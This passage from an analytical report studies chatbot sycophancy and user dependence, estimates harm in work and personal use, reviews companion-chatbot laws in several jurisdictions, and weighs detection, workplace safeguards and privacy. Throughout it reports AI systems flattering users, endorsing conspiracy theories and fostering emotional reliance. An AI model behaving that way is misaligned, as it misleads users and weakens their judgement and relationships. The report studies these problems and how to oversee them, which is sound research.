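which is close to break-even. If they did so in one out of ten, it would be about 1.5%, and tasks would produce roughly 15 cases in 1,000 conversations, compared with about 5 from personal use. So although a conversation about a relationship is much more likely to be sycophantic than one about a spreadsheet, tasks may well account for more cases in total.

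A count of cases treats a flattering comment on an email the same as a confirmed delusion. Total harm also depends on how many errors people miss and how much damage the missed ones do:

harm = cases × share missed × average damage.

Some of the evidence above gives plausible values for the share missed. The dermatology physicians who had been right rejected the system's wrong answers about 65% of the time. Among people who asked Claude for personal guidance, 22% mentioned having also turned to friends, professionals or other sources. Suppose, generously, that these sources would always put them right, and that people who did not mention any had none. Using the higher task rate of 1.5%, the missed cases would be

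- tasks: 14.7 × 0.35 ≈ 5.1
- personal: 4.75 × 0.78 ≈ 3.7.

The average missed personal error would then have to do about 1.4 times as much damage as the average missed task error for the totals to match. If workers caught 75% of task errors instead of 65%, the numbers of missed task and personal errors would be equal. The inputs are too rough to tell which total is larger, but they show that the threefold lead for tasks can disappear once people catch most of the task errors.

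Harm is harder to measure. Most sycophancy in either kind of use probably does little damage, such as delaying an apology by a week or leaving a report weaker than it could have been. The clearest harms that Sharma and colleagues describe are personal. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted. But the researchers filtered out purely technical conversations before rating anything, so they could have missed a sycophantic answer about a bridge design or a drug dose in a spreadsheet. The worst outcomes in the existing evidence are personal, which is a reason to give personal cases more weight, but it doesn't prove that task errors are never as serious.

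### Who catches the error

Work has more built-in checks than private life. A program crashes, a total doesn't balance, or a colleague reads the draft and objects. But a check helps only if the person can act on it. In Bo and colleagues' study, students could see their model's scores as they worked, and they sensed that they had improved the model less with the sycophantic chatbot. They could tell from the scores that something was wrong but not what, and the chatbot kept endorsing their mistaken theories. An experienced engineer would probably have looked for the cause elsewhere.

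People can also give up a check on their work without meaning to. One of the students stopped taking questions to teaching assistants or professors after finding that ChatGPT could answer them, and assumed that it would point out any mistakes. A sycophantic chatbot is least likely to do that when the student is confident and wrong.

Some work offers few ways to check whether a chatbot's praise is deserved. A chatbot might praise a manager's plan to enter a new market, but the results may take two years to arrive, and by then she can blame a failure on a recession or a competitor. Self-assessment is also hard to check. Anthropic describes a user who wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview declined to guess. No test would have exposed the flattery, and a colleague might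 have been too polite to point it out.

Career questions make up 26% of the personal guidance that people seek from Claude, and they concern both work and private life. If a chatbot wrongly assures someone that they should quit a job without a plan, nothing immediately shows them the mistake. The harm from sycophancy therefore depends less on whether a question is about work than on whether anything will contradict a bad answer in time.

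In private life, people usually rely on someone else to tell them when they are wrong, and a chatbot's affirmation can make that conversation seem unnecessary. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough after one talk with the sycophantic chatbot. The woman who left her sister's wedding might never ask the friend who would have told her to apologise.

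## Which users oversight should target

Regulators and developers who want to prevent chatbot dependence have to decide whom to protect. They can target a type of product, such as companion chatbots, a type of person, such as children, people who use a chatbot heavily, or people whose messages to it show signs of dependence. Or they can leave the job to employers, schools and professional regulators. Some dependent users will be missed if the rules cover only companion apps or workplaces, such as a programmer who can't work without a general-purpose assistant in the first case and a man grieving for a retired model in the second.

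### Companion products

If a law regulates a product, nobody has to monitor the people who use it. The company knows what it sells and can change the design for everyone. Companion chatbots are a sensible place to start because they usually combine a warm manner with personal topics, the two features that Kirk and colleagues found risky.

American states have mostly taken this approach. Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, and three were already in effect. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots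 for business or other narrow uses.

Companion chatbots are hard to separate from other chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT can keep someone company, and people don't use it only for productivity, so it may well count. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, calls the definition broad for this reason.

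New York has two laws that cover different sets of chatbots. Its first companion law, in the text reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in an ongoing, adaptive way, and exempts efficiency and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics. A general-purpose assistant might therefore avoid the first law through its marketing but would still fall under the second. The second law, however, restricts only what companies may offer to minors.

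A definition limited to companion apps misses most of the people it is meant for, because most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, as Kirk and colleagues' survey showed. It also burdens people who use companion apps for fiction or who lose interest within weeks, as most of the Replika users did in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. A broader definition covers more lonely users, but its duties have to be light enough for everyone else it covers. That allows a requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine but rules out a daily time limit.

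China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, learning services and question-answering tools that don't provide such interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that providers must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. This is the most direct ban on creating emotional dependence in any of these laws, and it protects adults as well as children. Where no other law sets a penalty, the fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

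### Minors and people in distress

Oversight could target children because they have less experience judging advice like a chatbot's, and the law already restricts what companies can sell them. Companies can also check users' ages more easily than their loneliness. Some evidence supports including people in distress too. Among the Chinese adolescents whom Huang and colleagues surveyed, anxiety and depression came before dependence.

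California strengthened its rules for minors in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) deletes the earlier law's special rules for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, minors will be limited by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or using disproportionate flattery.

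New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars chatbots from flattery and sycophancy towards minors, and from claiming to have human feelings or a personal relationship with the user. They also can't use personal information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before, which makes it harder for them to resemble a friend who remembers past conversations.

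These laws do nothing for a lonely man of 50, and the evidence on age gives little reason to think he is safer than a teenager. They may also burden people who are at no particular risk. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, a 17-year-old who spends three hours revising for an exam with it would reach California's limit unless a parent had raised it. Adults could reach it too, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections for children, and it can't lift the time limits until it knows that a user is an adult.

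China's measures also protect elderly users, mainly through warnings and guidance on healthy use. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), a Chinese law article on regulating these services more precisely, criticises the measures for defining vulnerable groups by a single criterion. It proposes adding people's mental state. This would cover a lonely man of 50, but a provider would first have to find out how he was feeling.

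The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Loneliness is not on the list. A separate ban on manipulative techniques might still protect a lonely adult. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with potentially serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. This ban can apply even if the company did not intend this, but the technique must seriously impair people's ability to make their own decisions and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so it would hardly cover an app whose users feel sad when the chatbot is unavailable.

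### The heaviest users

In the four-week ChatGPT trial, the people who used the chatbot most had the worst outcomes. A company can easily identify heavy users by counting minutes of use, without reading anyone's conversations.

The usual response to heavy use is a reminder. In China, providers must show users with signs of excessive dependence a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. OpenAI added "gentle reminders" to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions, but its announcement includes no figures on whether people take the breaks.

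A rule based on long sessions can miss very heavy users. Someone who opens a chatbot 40 times a day for five minutes each time uses it for

40 × 5 = 200 minutes,

or three hours and 20 minutes, without ever seeing a two-hour reminder. A daily total would catch this person but still miss the man who talks to his favourite model for twenty minutes a night and grieves when it disappears.

A rule that sends reminders to heavy users would remind a programmer all week. Most heavy ChatGPT users in Phang and colleagues' study rarely showed signs of emotional dependence, so the rule would mostly reach people with little or no sign of it. It is also unclear whether cutting hours would help the users who are dependent, because dependence may be causing their heavy use. Heavy use is therefore a better reason to offer someone information than to restrict them.

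### What developers look for in conversations

Looking for signs of dependence itself should be more precise, because developers could identify the grieving man despite his short sessions and leave most programmers alone. But developers have only recently begun to do this. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the research with MIT.

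In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The tests use conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. In OpenAI's example, a user would rather talk to AIs than to real people, and the model replies warmly but encourages contact with others. On more than 1,000 such conversations, OpenAI's automatic graders judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI estimates that unacceptable replies in recent everyday use fell by about 80%.

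Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics that OpenAI tested, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the automatic score of 97% is more exact than the experts' judgement. These tests all grade replies, and a model could give an excellent answer to someone who prefers it to people even if that person still comes back every night.

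OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance. Anthropic has done comparable work on Claude, including a study of personal guidance and Sharma and colleagues' ratings of reliance.

Neither company's published measures track practical reliance. OpenAI's category concerns emotional attachment, and Sharma and colleagues left out purely technical conversations. Anthropic did study skill loss in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 programmers, but that was not product monitoring. Practical reliance would also be difficult to track from conversations, because a request to fix a bug looks the same whether the programmer could have fixed it in five minutes or has forgotten how.

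### How many flags would be right

Suppose a company wants to find emotionally dependent users and do something about them. Take OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users as the true rate, and assume a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector's accuracy is invented. For every million users, the results would be:

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
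|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged users who are really dependent is

1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 11.9%,

or about one in eight. The detector is wrong about only 1% of the people who aren't dependent, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the flags. OpenAI describes the same problem in its own monitoring and compares it to testing for a rare disease. Among 800 million weekly users, this detector would flag about 9 million people, 8 million of them wrongly.

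For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 740 people who aren't dependent. If the true rate of dependence were 0.05%, only about 4% of flags would be right.

How much these mistakes matter depends on what happens to a flagged user. There are about 7.4 wrong flags for every right one, so an intervention does more good than harm only if it helps a dependent person more than about 7.4 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake. A message that takes two seconds to dismiss could easily meet that standard. Locking an account or telling a relative probably would not. For example, a novelist who had spent the week writing love scenes with ChatGPT might have to explain the flag to her husband.

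Intrusive oversight is easier to justify when someone's life may be in danger, because the possible benefit is so much larger. China requires providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when they detect a life-threatening situation. California's new law requires companies to respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, either by notifying a parent with a linked account or by giving the child direct access to a crisis line. New York's rule is less intrusive and covers users of all ages. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) requires companion chatbots to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, which does little harm if the detector is wrong.

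Companies can also make flags more reliable by combining signs, for example by running the detector only on heavy users. Suppose the heaviest tenth of users contains two-thirds of the dependent ones, which is also an invented figure. Among a million users, that group would have 100,000 people, of whom 1,000, or 1%, are dependent. The same detector would correctly flag 900 of them and wrongly flag 990 other users, so about 48% of its flags would be right (900 / 1,890). But it would not check the 500 dependent people outside the group, including any who talk to a chatbot for only twenty minutes a night.

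Waiting for a second flag the following week helps less than it seems to, because the detector's mistakes tend to repeat. The novelist who is wrongly flagged one week is still writing the same novel the next. If mistakes were independent from week to week, only about 100 people per million would be wrongly flagged twice, compared with 1,215 correctly. But if half of the people wrongly flagged in the first week were flagged again in the second, 4,993 people per million would be wrongly flagged twice, and only about a fifth of the double flags would be right.

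Some measures don't require a detector that picks out individuals. A developer can train a model to encourage human contact whenever loneliness comes up, and users who don't need the encouragement can ignore it. The developer can also reduce sycophancy for everyone, which is simpler still.

### Employers, schools and professional regulators

Practical reliance is easiest to assess where people work or study. An employer knows which skills a job still requires. A school can set an exam without AI, and a professional regulator can test what a doctor or an engineer can do unaided.

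Laws on dependence mostly leave work alone.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Most relevant duty | Treatment of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Break reminders for known minors | Exempts bots used only for productivity and similar purposes |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties start July 2027 | Time limits for minors; no encouraging emotional reliance | Exempts chatbots offered only to staff for work |
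| New York, first law | In force | Crisis referrals at any age | Exempts employee productivity systems |
| New York, second law | Starts January 2027 | No flattery or simulated companionship for minors | Exempts employee productivity systems |
| China's measures | In force | No inducing emotional dependence at any age | Excludes work assistants without continuing emotional interaction |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts December 2027 at the earliest | Awareness of over-reliance | Covers high-risk systems only |

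None of these rules addresses practical reliance among adult workers, though the last one, on over-reliance, comes closest. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to supply high-risk systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output automatically. High-risk systems include those for employment decisions, education and credit. A recruiter whose software ranks job applicants would therefore have this protection, but an analyst who writes reports with a general-purpose assistant normally would not. Even for the recruiter, Article 14 requires only help in staying aware of the bias, and does not require anyone to measure how many errors she accepts.

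Amendments in July 2026 weakened this protection further. The duties for systems in areas such as employment and education will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The AI Act had also required companies to ensure a certain level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the amended text, the Commission and member states instead "support and facilitate" companies' efforts, which reduces what each company has to prove.

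The drawback of leaving the problem to employers is that a manager who has raised the analyst's daily target benefits from her reliance, at least until something goes wrong, and has little reason to slow her down. Professional regulators don't have this conflict of interest, but most jobs have no regulator. The lonely freelance translator has neither an employer nor a regulator, and even if she had colleagues, they wouldn't see her talking to ChatGPT in the evening. Strict workplace rules would also make some people waste time practising skills they no longer need, such as long division for an accountant.

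### Safeguards for work users

The simplest safeguard is regular practice without AI. The analyst takes 40 minutes per report with AI and, when she is in practice, 60 without it. If she wrote one report in ten unaided, her average would be

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 minutes.

That costs two minutes a report, and timing the unaided reports would also show whether she is losing her skill.

Nobody has shown that one report in ten is enough to keep an experienced worker in practice. The closest trial evidence comes from the AI empathy coach and the GPT-4 mathematics tutor, and it suggests having trainees attempt a task before the AI does it. Those trials studied learning, so they provide little evidence about someone with twenty years' experience.

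A second safeguard is to measure over-reliance directly by testing how many errors people accept. An employer could plant known mistakes in AI drafts, count how many reach the final version, and remove those before anyone relies on the work. Researchers have used planted errors in experiments, but there seems to be no trial of whether regular checks make workers more careful.

Such checks work better for teams than for individuals. If a worker catches 65% of errors and the employer plants 20, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly

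65% ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 65% ± 21 percentage points.

The employer could easily mistake an average worker for a careless one. With 200 errors spread across a team of similar workers, the range shrinks to about 7 points either way. A company can therefore learn whether its staff are checking AI output without scoring each person.

The safeguard with the best trial evidence is a less agreeable chatbot. In Bo and colleagues' trial, students debugged far better with a corrective chatbot than with a sycophantic one. They enjoyed the two about equally, so an employer could probably make a corrective assistant the default without much resistance. The gain over an ordinary chatbot would probably be smaller, but Batista and Griffiths' number game suggests there would be one. New York will soon require companies to remove flattery for minors, and the trials suggest that adults at work would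 benefit from the same change.

### Paternalism and privacy

Adults are free to spend every evening playing video games, so it may seem wrong to stop them from spending every evening with a chatbot. Many of these users know what they are doing, and the fulfilled users in Liu and colleagues' survey would probably resent an intervention. Identifying dependent users can also mean analysing some of the most private things people write. Users who suspect that a company is monitoring them for distress may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some may have nobody else to tell.

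This objection is strongest against locking accounts or contacting relatives when an adult's life isn't in danger. Someone may reasonably prefer a chatbot's company to none, and seven out of eight flags in the screening example were wrong. The objection still applies if a program reads the chats, because the novelist may not care whether a person or a program classified her love scenes as a symptom.

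The objection that oversight overrides users' choices is much weaker against measures that inform people or leave them a choice. People who don't notice a chatbot's sycophancy, like most of the students Bo and colleagues studied, can't have chosen to accept the risk. Others already think they rely on AI too heavily. A chatbot could show users how many hours they had used it that week, or offer a setting in which they attempt each task before seeing an answer. Users could turn off either feature. Removing flattery for everyone does override a preference, since people choosing between chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment favoured the sycophantic one. But a developer could still let adults switch flattery back on.

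Protecting only children still raises the privacy problem, because companies have to find out which users are children. Under New York's new law, a company can't just take a user's word that she is an adult. Until detailed rules take effect, it must offer more than one way to check, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must generally delete the information straight after the check. These limits reduce the intrusion, but adults who have no problem with chatbots will still have to go through an age check.

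At work, the main privacy risk is that employers will read employees' chatbot conversations. An employee who asks for help with a difficult colleague may also discuss burnout or whether to quit, and could lose a promotion if her manager read the conversation. Employers can check for over-reliance without these conversations by testing the finished work. They can also let employees keep the results of unaided practice private unless the job requires proof of the skill.
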